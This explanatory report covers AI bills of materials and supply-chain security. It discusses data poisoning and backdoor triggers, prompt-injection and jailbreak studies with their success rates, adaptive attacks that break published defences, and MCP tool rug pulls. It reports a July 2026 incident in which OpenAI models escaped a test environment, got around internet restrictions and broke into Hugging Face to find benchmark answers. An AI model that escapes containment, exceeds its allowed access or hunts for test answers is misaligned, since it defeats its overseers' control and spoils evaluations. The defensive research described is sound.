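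Developers can use software to read all 300 million documents instead of relying on a random sample, but source labels can still reduce the number of false alarms. For example, a filter that catches every poisoned document but wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000 would flag 250 poisoned documents and about 30,000 clean ones across the whole dataset. On the suspect source alone, it would flag the same 250 and about 300 clean ones, which a small team could check in a few days. Real filters will miss some poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues note that a filter has to catch nearly all of them when an attack needs so few, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a kind of poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data.

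Public summaries of training data, such as those EU law requires from some developers, are too coarse for this kind of search. Knowing that a model was trained on "web pages" or on a list of large websites doesn't help anyone find 250 documents. The developer needs a private index that gives the source of each document, and outsiders have to rely on the developer to search it.

### Tracing a bad output to its data

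Tracing starts instead with a bad output that someone has noticed. An investigator then tries to work out which training examples caused it. This can give the investigator a reason to suspect particular data, which was assumed in the previous calculation.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that traces a mistake by an image or malware classifier back to poisoned training data. The tool groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters. It then approximately removes one group's influence on the model, without retraining from scratch, and checks whether the model still makes the mistake. If it does, the tool rules out that group. It divides the remaining examples into new groups and repeats the process until only the examples that likely caused the mistake are left.

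Across six kinds of attack, the tool found nearly 97 per cent of the poisoned examples, and more than 98 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later found that the tool did worse when the training data was unbalanced, meaning some categories had many more examples than others.

For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples (5 per cent) so that a short trigger at the start of a request changed the sentiment of the model's answer. The paper's proposed method, which compares how training examples and the bad output affect the model's internal representations, ranked almost all of the poisoned examples above the clean ones. Older methods, which compare effects on the model's parameters, did badly because the clean and poisoned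 examples were so similar.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports much weaker results for a conditional backdoor. It scores methods from 0 to 1 on how well they rank poisoned examples above clean ones. In one set of tests, a random ranking scored 0.105 and the best method scored 0.296. Of the 5 per cent of examples that this method ranked as most suspicious, about a third were poisoned, compared with about a tenth of a random selection.

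In the same tests, the method did slightly worse than chance when it looked for examples that had influenced the model's whole response, but it reached 0.296 when it looked for examples that had made the model prefer one answer over the alternatives. An investigator who doesn't know how the backdoor works may not know which kind of example to look for.

Both studies searched much smaller collections than a base model's training data. Finding 250 bad examples among 5,000 is much easier than finding them among 300 million, where clean documents outnumber them by more than a million to one. Even a very good ranking could put thousands of clean documents at the top. Source labels could help again. If 40 of the 1,000 most suspicious documents came from the same obscure forum, that forum would be worth checking even if the ranking was wrong about most of the other documents.

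Tracing is easier in systems that look up documents before they answer, because they can log which documents they used. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a tool that starts from a question that produced a wrong answer. It retrieves the texts most relevant to the question, judges which of them caused the error, removes those and repeats until no poisoned texts are left among the top results. Deleting the poisoned texts also solves the problem, because they are in a reference library and not in the model.

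Tracing an attack through training data requires more preparation. Investigators need the exact data and, for some methods, copies of the model from different points in training. The tool in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* is for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It relies on a central server that has saved the model and each participant's changes at selected points. Nobody can create these records after an attack. An AIBOM wouldn't contain such large files, but it could list their locations and hashes so that investigators can find them and confirm that they are the right ones.

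The retailer has both shop-dialogues and its own support transcripts, so it could trace a bad answer to either. If the backdoor came from base-text, whose sources are withheld, the retailer would have to ask the base model's developer to investigate.

### Finding the models that inherited the poison

After investigators find poisoned data, they need to know which models learned from it. With good lineage records, the search is simple:

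```
affected = models trained on a poisoned version of the dataset
repeat until nothing new is found:
    add every model derived from an affected model
    add every model trained on text that an affected model wrote
```

This search goes down the dependency graph, whereas the search for parse-kit went up from a library to the products that contained it. Versions and hashes matter at the start of the search. If the malicious contributor joined shop-dialogues in June, a model trained on the May version isn't affected, but a search by name alone would lead to its recall.

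If a model's records don't name its parent, a search that starts from the parent will miss that model and any models derived from it. Suppose that half of all derived models have records that name their parent. A search would then find about half of the models derived directly from a poisoned one, but only a quarter of the next generation and an eighth of the one after that. The first step, finding the models trained on a poisoned dataset, may also fail, since only 39 per cent of the AIBOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated named any dataset.

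The result is a list of models to investigate, some of which may be harmless. Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found with the German one, but it can also fail to remove it, as Hu and colleagues found with the malicious command. If investigators know the trigger, they can test each model in minutes by typing it. The retailer would type "cobalt umbrella" to its assistant and see whether it offered a refund. If they know only that an attacker tampered with the data, ordinary tests can't rule out a backdoor, and the cautious choice would be to retrain the model from a version saved before it was trained on the poisoned data.

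In a recall, someone must also tell the people who run the derived models. A developer can warn its paying customers, but it may not know who downloaded an open-weight model. Those users would have to hear about the problem and search their own AIBOMs. The *AIBoMGen* platform signs a separate AIBOM for each training job but does not yet link them automatically into a full lineage chain, a step its developers leave for future work.

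### Tests of AIBOMs against poisoning

No published experiment seems to have tested an AIBOM as a defence against poisoning, for example by measuring whether it helps investigators find the poison sooner or recall the right models. The studies above test hashes, source labels and tracing separately, mostly on data the researchers had prepared.

Some AIBOM proposals mention poisoning. Safronov and colleagues list detecting poisoned data as a use for TAIBOM, their signed parts list. TAIBOM records a signed hash for each version of a dataset, so a change after signing would cause an error, and an investigator could look for the same hash in other training runs. Safronov and colleagues support this with a table comparing TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX, not with an experiment. The comparison is a little unfair because they give SPDX and CycloneDX no credit in the table for detecting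 altered datasets, although they acknowledge in the text that CycloneDX supports hash-based checks.

A hash can't reveal poison that was in the data before anyone signed it, so "tampering detection" would be a more accurate name for this use. The *AIBoMGen* paper is more explicit about this limit and warns that poisoned datasets in a valid format "will evade detection", because the platform doesn't judge the data's quality or the intent behind it.

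*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues more modestly that a search of software dependencies can't reveal poisoned data, but that recording where datasets came from helps with investigations after an incident. This fits the evidence better, because source labels and lineage are most useful once someone suspects a problem. Hu and colleagues reach a similar position from the attacker's side. They want developers to treat the provenance of training data as part of an agent's security, but since nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

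A direct test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could poison one source in a fine-tuning set, train several generations of models and give the same bad output to two groups of investigators, one with complete AIBOMs and the other with only model cards. They would then compare how long each group took to find the source, how many clean sources it wrongly blamed and how many affected models it missed. They could repeat the test with AIBOMs as incomplete as those on Hugging Face, and with the poison spread over many sources, the case in which the records would probably help least.

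## Detecting attacks on a running system

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can list the dataset that contains poisoned training data, but an adversarial input doesn't change any of the system's components. AIBOMs generated just before and just after such an attack would therefore be identical.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, from prompt injections, in which someone tries to make a system act against its user's wishes. An injection is indirect if the attacker leaves the instruction in material that the system will read later, such as an email, a web page or a delivery note. If a customer asks about a delivery, for example, the model receives the question and the delivery note as one stretch of text, and may obey an instruction in the note.

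*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested 13 leading models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded, with at least one success against every model. The participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. Developers have since released newer models.

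Documentation can help against these attacks only indirectly, by showing defenders what to test, what to buy and what to watch.

### Weaknesses that models inherit

A fine-tuned model often keeps its base model's weaknesses, so a defender who knows the base model can start with the attacks already published against it.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how often this works. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on five ordinary tasks each, including writing code and solving maths problems. They then prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests and tried them on the fine-tuned models. They counted a jailbreak as a success only if it worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

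When Tan and colleagues ran GCG, an established jailbreak method, on the base model alone, 9.4 to 39.6 per cent of the jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the base model. Their own method also uses fine-tuned copies that the attacker makes to learn which jailbreaks are likely to survive fine-tuning, and it succeeded 62.6 to 89.0 per cent of the time. Extra training on human preferences lowered that range only to 54–76 per cent, and compressing the models made little difference.

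Even the lower figures are useful to a defender, who can try many prompts. If each published prompt has a 24.4 per cent chance of working, the GCG result for Llama 2 7B, the chance that at least one of ten works is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.244)^10 ≈ 94%
```

For Llama 2 13B, whose result was 9.4 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent. Similar prompts tend to fail together, so the true chances are probably lower.

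A defender can use a model's lineage to decide where to start, but attacks prepared on unrelated models can also work. When Tan and colleagues prepared jailbreaks on an unrelated base model, the success rate usually fell, but it stayed above 60 per cent for many pairs of models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found a similar pattern among 20 open-weight models from three families. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and measured how similarly each pair of models represented ordinary text. Success with a strong jailbreak on one model was never a poor predictor of success on a very similar model, and some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses.

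Angell and colleagues also trained models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. This made jailbreaks transfer better between each trained model and the one it imitated, although they shared no weights. A lineage record should therefore name the model that supplied the weights and any model whose answers the developer used for training.

Finding an inherited weakness is easier than removing it. Tan and colleagues tried six existing defences on four of the model families, and the best one for each family lowered their attack's success rate by only 15 to 22 percentage points. Their own defence secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing that model's answers. It lowered the success rate to between 18 and 31 per cent. But rearranging the weights can also defeat most of the measurements that Bin Adil and Aamir's tool uses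 to identify a model's parent, so a company that used this defence would make its own AIBOM harder for outsiders to check.

These experiments give good reason to record lineage, though neither team compared defenders who had such a record with defenders who didn't. An attacker could also use the record to choose a model to practise on, and that risk bears on who should be allowed to see it.

### What a robustness score can tell a buyer

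A retailer that hasn't yet chosen a model can compare how models performed in published attack tests. In the competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't pick a target by reputation.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the results. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models weren't consistently more secure, so a buyer can't rely on general ability in place of a security test. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. The buyer of a less robust model is therefore exposed to attacks that people developed against more robust models.

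*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compares four models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. These figures matter less to a retailer, whose main worry is a planted instruction rather than a customer asking about weapons.

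Developers' own reports are harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published attack success rates for Opus 4.6 in different settings and for up to 200 attempts, while Google reported only relative improvements for Gemini 3. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but no results for repeated attempts.

The number of attempts can greatly change a score. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that also hosted the competition. The last column shows what would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

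| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap in the last row suggests that the model resists some attacks no matter how often the attacker tries, so a buyer can't work out the risk of 100 attempts from the result for one. The single-attempt figure is nine times the same model's 0.5 per cent in the competition. Both numbers may be correct, because the benchmark used particularly strong attacks and the competition counted every participant's failed experiments.

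A score against a fixed set of attacks can be even more misleading. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text and adds an instruction to pay more attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate against these two rose from as low as 1 per cent with a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95 per cent for both with adapted attacks.

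Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A defence that fails their test may still deter someone seeking a small gain, such as a free pair of shoes. But a buyer who saw only the 1 per cent figure would have badly misjudged what a determined attacker could do.

An average failure rate can also hide the result that matters most to a particular buyer. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which AI attackers revise their attacks over several rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates of 8.3 and 11.1 per cent. In one of the 21 scenarios, however, attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Opus (uncertainty range 36 to 80 per cent) and 7 per cent against GPT-5.4 (1 to 30 per cent). These ranges are wide but do not overlap. The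 models' rankings also varied a lot between scenarios.

The G7 list has an element for security metrics, where a supplier could report such results. A percentage alone would be nearly useless, so the supplier should also name the test, its date and the exact model version, and state which safeguards were on, how many attempts the attackers had and whether they could adapt. The retailer would still need to test its finished assistant, because its own fine-tuning, prompt template and tools all affect the result.

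### Turning a description into a baseline

To notice an attack in progress, a defender needs to know what the system normally does. Documentation can supply part of that baseline. Suppose the retailer gives its assistant a tool for issuing refunds and records what the assistant is supposed to receive, reach and do. Its engineers could turn each statement into a rule that a monitoring program checks:

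| Documented behaviour | Monitoring rule | What could break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers send short messages about orders | Flag very long messages or unusual characters | A jailbreak copied from the internet |
| The assistant exchanges data only with the customer and the delivery company | Block every other destination | An instruction to send an address to an outside site |
| It may read only the current customer's orders | Block other order numbers | An attempt to see a stranger's purchases |
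| It may refund up to £30 per order | Block larger refunds and flag sudden increases in their number | An instruction to refund an expensive order |

The second and third rules are the most reliable because the program can check them exactly, without judging what a message means. The first rule will raise false alarms, for example when a customer pastes in a long email. An attacker can also avoid it by writing a short, ordinary-looking message.

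Rules like these catch only actions outside the documented limits. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's current task, such as marking an email as read while sorting email. The equivalent at the retailer would be a delivery note that causes the assistant to refund £25 for a parcel that arrived safely. The assistant is allowed to issue refunds, the amount is within the limit and the order belongs to the customer, so the monitoring program would not flag the refund unless it also checked the delivery record.

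The retailer can still investigate such a refund later if it keeps adequate logs. A useful entry ties the action to the versions in the AIBOM:

```
time             2026-11-20 14:03:22 UTC
conversation     7f31
assistant        order-assistant 3.3
model            support-model 2026-10-14  (9c41…e07b)
prompt template  13  (a44d…02c8)
text read        order-lookup, delivery note 88120
tool call        refund, order 5512, £25
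result           paid
```

An investigator could work from this entry as follows:

1. Open delivery note 88120 and find the planted instruction.
2. Search the other logs for the same or similar wording, and list the refunds that followed.
3. Run the conversation again with the same model and template, in a copy of the system that can't pay anyone.
4. Change the template or the refund rule and check whether the attack still works.

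Without the version numbers, the investigator might run the third step on a newer model that doesn't follow the instruction, and wrongly conclude that the note was harmless. Language models can also respond differently to the same text, so failing to reproduce the behavior once doesn't prove much, even with the right version.

Someone also has to read the logs. Dziemian and colleagues point out that many agent systems already show users a history of the agent's actions, but that these histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A harmful action can therefore go unnoticed even though the system recorded it.

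### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A large attack on Hugging Face shows what monitoring and logs can do, and how much of this depends on formal documentation. The attacker was an AI agent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that it got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system and ran code on one of its machines. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of connected computers) over a weekend. This was a conventional break-in, but like a prompt injection, it began with outside data that the system was meant to process.

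Hugging Face noticed the attack because its monitoring system uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. The system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals, none of which revealed it alone. In a post dated Thursday, the company said only that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", so the agent had probably been active for the whole weekend before it was detected. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not always happened before.

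The investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to interpret. With AI agents to analyse them, they:

- reconstructed the order of events;
- identified which credentials the attacker had touched;
- extracted signs of the attack that defenders could search for elsewhere;
- separated real damage from decoy activity.

Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The list of credentials was perhaps the most valuable result because it showed the company which ones it had to replace. The company also began replacing others as a precaution.

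The investigators first sent the logs to commercial models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

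Hugging Face's later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from the agent's own logs. These logs were on a code sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent had been running its commands. Most victims will never see the attacker's side of an intrusion in such detail. The case therefore shows how useful a full log is, but not that Hugging Face's own logs would have been enough.

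When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it also couldn't tell from the logs who was responsible or which model had powered the agent. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were looking for answers to a cybersecurity benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI had restricted their internet access, but they got around this through a previously unknown flaw in a program that stores copies of software packages.

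It is unclear when OpenAI realised what had happened. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised only after Hugging Face's disclosure. If so, nobody at OpenAI recognised for about a week that its models had broken a very simple baseline, that they should not reach the open internet. Documenting the expected behaviour was of little use without an effective way to check that the models followed it.

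Hugging Face doesn't mention an AIBOM or a documented baseline in its disclosure. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, argues that its existing rules already cover the kinds of behaviour involved, such as credential theft. Elastic has a commercial interest in this claim and matched its rules to the attack afterwards, but the claim is plausible because stealing credentials is suspicious on almost any system. A parts list may have been more useful for checking Hugging Face's published packages and container images (packaged copies of software ready to run), which the company reports it verified and found clean. Trusted hashes would make such a check quick, though the company doesn't explain how it did it.

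### Approved tools and hostile pages

An attacker can also tamper with an agent's outside tools. When a developer connects a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool's server sends a definition that includes the tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model reads this description to decide when and how to use the tool, so an instruction hidden there works like any other prompt injection.

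A server can offer a harmless tool description while the retailer reviews it and replace it later, a trick known as a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that current client programs do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for stricter tool definitions, explains that clients typically don't check the full definition again after a user approves a tool, so a change that keeps the same name and version doesn't trigger a new approval request.

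An inventory of approved tools can close this gap:

1. When the retailer approves a tool, it saves the server's address, the version, the full definition and a hash of the definition.
2. Each time the agent connects, a program fetches the current definition and computes its hash.
3. If the hash or the address differs, the program blocks the tool and shows an engineer the old and new text side by side.

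Existing tools already do parts of this. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes MCP-Scan, a scanner that looks for suspicious tool descriptions, pins trusted tools to their approved form and checks them against a list before deployment.

The retailer has to save the tool definitions itself, because the public MCP registry doesn't keep them. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 of the registry's servers in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in any of their 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6 per cent had silently changed something they advertised, such as rewriting a description under the same name. Another finding is more worrying: 370 of these servers (4.2 per cent) had moved to a different host while keeping their registry identity. A user who had approved the tool by name alone would not have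 known that requests were now going somewhere else. Kraishan doesn't claim that these moves were attacks, and companies change hosting providers for ordinary reasons.

Most alerts from such an inventory will probably concern legitimate updates. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed a set of MCP servers over successive versions and found that developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent. The alerts may still be infrequent enough to manage. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that only 3.3 per cent of servers changed their registry description within 30 days. At that rate, a company with 20 servers would see a change about every six weeks. However, these descriptions are at most 100 characters long, and the full tool definitions may change more often.

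Bharti also tested whether an auditor could save work by rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. An auditor with time to recheck 5 per cent of the registry would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Comparing every hash takes little computation and catches all of these changes, as long as the program prepares the text the same way each time. In one of Bharti's checks, a difference in how two programs handled spaces produced 34 false alarms among 781 records.

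A matching hash shows that a tool's description hasn't changed, but its behavior may have. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to give different responses even though every recorded server version stayed the same. The experiment didn't establish whether any of the changes were malicious. Fixing a version number therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool will keep behaving the same way, particularly if the tool is remote and, like a rented model, can change unannounced. Repeating a few test requests can reveal some of these changes, but a tool that reports live information will also give new answers simply because that information has changed.

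None of these checks helps when a genuine tool brings back hostile text:

| Attack on the agent | Does the tool inventory reveal it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| The server changes a tool's description | Yes, if a program checks the hash at each connection | An engineer who compares the two versions |
| The server moves to another host | Yes, if the inventory includes the address | Asking the supplier about the move |
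| The tool behaves differently under the same description | No | Repeated test requests |
| The tool was malicious when the retailer approved it | No | Review before approval |
| A web page, email or delivery note contains an instruction | No | Limits on what the agent may do next, and logs |

The retailer can't prepare a list of hashes for the last attack, because the agent's job is to read pages and messages that nobody has seen before. A web-browsing tool can deliver a hostile page while working as its definition describes.

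The inventory can still help to limit the damage if it also records whether outsiders can write the text each tool returns, and whether the tool can spend money, send data or change records. The order lookup returns delivery notes that outsiders may have written, and the refund tool spends money. An engineer who saw both entries could require a person to approve any refund that the assistant proposes after reading a delivery note. A malicious note would then have to deceive both the assistant and that person to cause a refund.

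## Audits, legal duties and who may see the records

So far, only the retailer's own engineers have relied on its records. An insurer, a regulator or another shop that wants to buy the assistant may need to rely on them too. Complete records can still be wrong, so someone has to compare them with the system they describe.

### Auditing the retailer's assistant

Suppose another shop wants to license the assistant and sends an auditor in late November 2026. The retailer provides its signed AIBOM, a security test report, and access to its servers and logs. The auditor then goes through four steps:

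1. Choose a claim that matters to the buyer. The retailer claims that its live assistant passed a test for planted instructions on 3 November.
2. Trace the claim to evidence. The test report names order-assistant 3.2, support-model 2026-10-14 and prompt template 12. The AIBOM of 2 November lists the same versions and hashes.
3. Test a sample. The auditor picks three live servers and hashes the weights on each, and all three match. The auditor then picks 60 recent log entries at random. They name the right model, but they also name order-assistant 3.3 and prompt template 13.
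4. Report the gaps. After the test, the engineers changed the template and added the refund tool. The AIBOM leaves out the tool, and nobody has tested whether a planted instruction can trigger a refund.

Both documents had valid signatures and were accurate when signed, but they described an older version of the assistant, so the retailer's claim was false. An auditor who checked only that the documents existed would have accepted the claim.

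| Claim | Check that a document exists | Check that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The live model is support-model 2026-10-14 | The AIBOM gives its hash | Hash the weights on servers the auditor picks |
| The AIBOM covers every library | The AIBOM declares its list complete | Scan a running server and compare the two lists |
| The assistant can't refund more than £30 | A written policy sets the limit | Request a £31 refund in a copy of the system |
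| The engineers fine-tuned the model on only two datasets | The AIBOM names both | Compare the training logs with the stored files, though an unlogged training run would not show up |

The auditor, not the retailer, should choose the servers and log entries, since the retailer could pick ones it knows to be in order. A small sample can miss rare errors. If 5 per cent of the log entries are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong entry. If only 0.5 per cent are wrong, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal careless habits but will probably miss a single well-hidden exception. Programs can check every hash, so auditors should sample only the records that a person has to read.

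Even a comparison with the running system can miss a flaw. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) describes how AI coding assistants copy a vulnerable function from an open-source library and rewrite it slightly inside a company's own code. The library never appears in the project's package files, so an SBOM made from those files matches them but omits the flaw. Trent recommends generating the SBOM from the finished product, but acknowledges that scanners don't automatically detect a rewritten function there either.

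An accurate SBOM can still list harmful packages. Coding assistants sometimes invent package names, and attackers register those names and wait for someone to install the packages. An auditor therefore also needs to check who published each package and when.

### What official assessors check

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a law on the security of hardware and software products, includes both kinds of check in a procedure called EU-type examination. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products) first examines the manufacturer's documents. It then checks that specimens of the product match them and runs tests.

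Many products never go through this examination. If a product isn't on the act's lists of important or critical products, its manufacturer can assess it internally and declare that it complies. When a notified body examines a product, it may release its report only if the manufacturer agrees. A customer may therefore see the certificate but not the problems the assessors found.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test datasets of a high-risk AI system, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess the system and have exhausted the checks based on documents and data, or found them insufficient. Leaving the source code until last protects trade secrets, but it also means that an investigation starts with what the company has chosen to write down.

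### The EU AI Act after the 2026 postponement

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest documentation duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or acts as a safety component in a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028.

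Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, a provider has to write the technical documentation before selling a high-risk system and then keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include:

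- any pre-trained systems from other parties, and how the provider changed them;
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected and cleaned it;
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have signed and dated;
- the cybersecurity measures in place.

Annex IV covers much of the same ground as the voluntary G7 guidance, but it doesn't require hashes, package identifiers or a machine-readable format. A provider could therefore comply with a thorough document that scanners can't search.

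The act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, they must be appropriately accurate and secure, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. A provider that meets the CRA's security requirements is treated as meeting the article's security requirements, to the extent that its declaration under the CRA covers them.

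A company can write this documentation only if its suppliers share what they know. The act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this duty. People who publish open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model, which others can use for many tasks.

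The retailer's assistant answers questions about parcels, so it probably isn't high-risk. If the retailer used a similar model to rank job applicants, it would have to prepare all of this.

### Duties for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models already have documentation duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* gives their starting date as 2 August 2025, though the European Commission (2025) allows models released before then until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out three kinds of document, each for different readers:

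- The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and national authorities can request technical documentation on the model's training and testing.
- Companies that build on the model receive information about its capabilities and limits, subject to trade secrets.
- The public gets a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the first two if they publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, a category for the most advanced models. If example-lab released base-7b under an open-source licence, it wouldn't have to give the retailer any documentation beyond what it publishes, which must include the training-data summary. That summary would give more detail than the "sources withheld" in the retailer's AIBOM, but not enough to trace poisoned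 data.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's CRA explicitly requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". They must give it to a regulator that makes a reasoned request, but they don't have to publish it, and they can decide whether to give it to users.

If the retailer sold its assistant as software, its SBOM could meet the legal minimum without listing parse-kit, the component with the flaw. The retailer's serving program, serve-kit, is a top-level dependency, but parse-kit is two levels further down, because serve-kit relies on web-kit, which relies on parse-kit. The Commission may still specify the format and contents of SBOMs, and could require deeper lists. Trent describes the German cybersecurity agency's guideline as the practical reference until the Commission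 does so.

The reporting duties already apply. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) confirms that the reporting platform opened as planned on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must report it through the platform, which is run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Suppose the retailer sells its assistant to other shops and learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone is attacking it through parse-kit:

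| Deadline | What the retailer must do |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (24 hours) | Send an early warning |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | Describe the product, the flaw, the attack and any measures users can take |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Send a final report |

The retailer must also tell the affected users. These duties cover products sold before December 2027 as well, so a company may have to report on software for which it never made an SBOM.

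A good inventory makes a 24-hour deadline easier to meet, and Trent notes that several observers consider such an inventory practically necessary. However, the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. A company with a poor inventory may become aware later, so the reporting rule alone doesn't reward companies for looking for attacks. From December 2027, other parts of the act partly correct this by requiring manufacturers to fix flaws without delay and barring them from selling products with known exploitable flaws.

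Companies that break the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Those that give regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information face a separate fine of up to €5 million or 1 per cent, so they have a reason to make their documents accurate as well as complete.

### The US retreat from standard forms

The United States has moved away from uniform requirements for government suppliers. After the SolarWinds attack, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required federal agencies to collect self-attestation forms in which software suppliers declared that they followed secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as an attempt to standardise how the government evaluated its software supply chain.

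On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) cancelled the requirement. OMB called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and overlooked insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may still use the form and write contracts that entitle them to a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, OMB advises them to ask for an SBOM of the running system, which is more useful than a list made before release.

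The form was weak evidence because suppliers filled it in about themselves, but at least they all used the same one. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the new arrangement as decentralised and its practical effect as still unclear. If every agency asks for something different, suppliers could have more paperwork than before.

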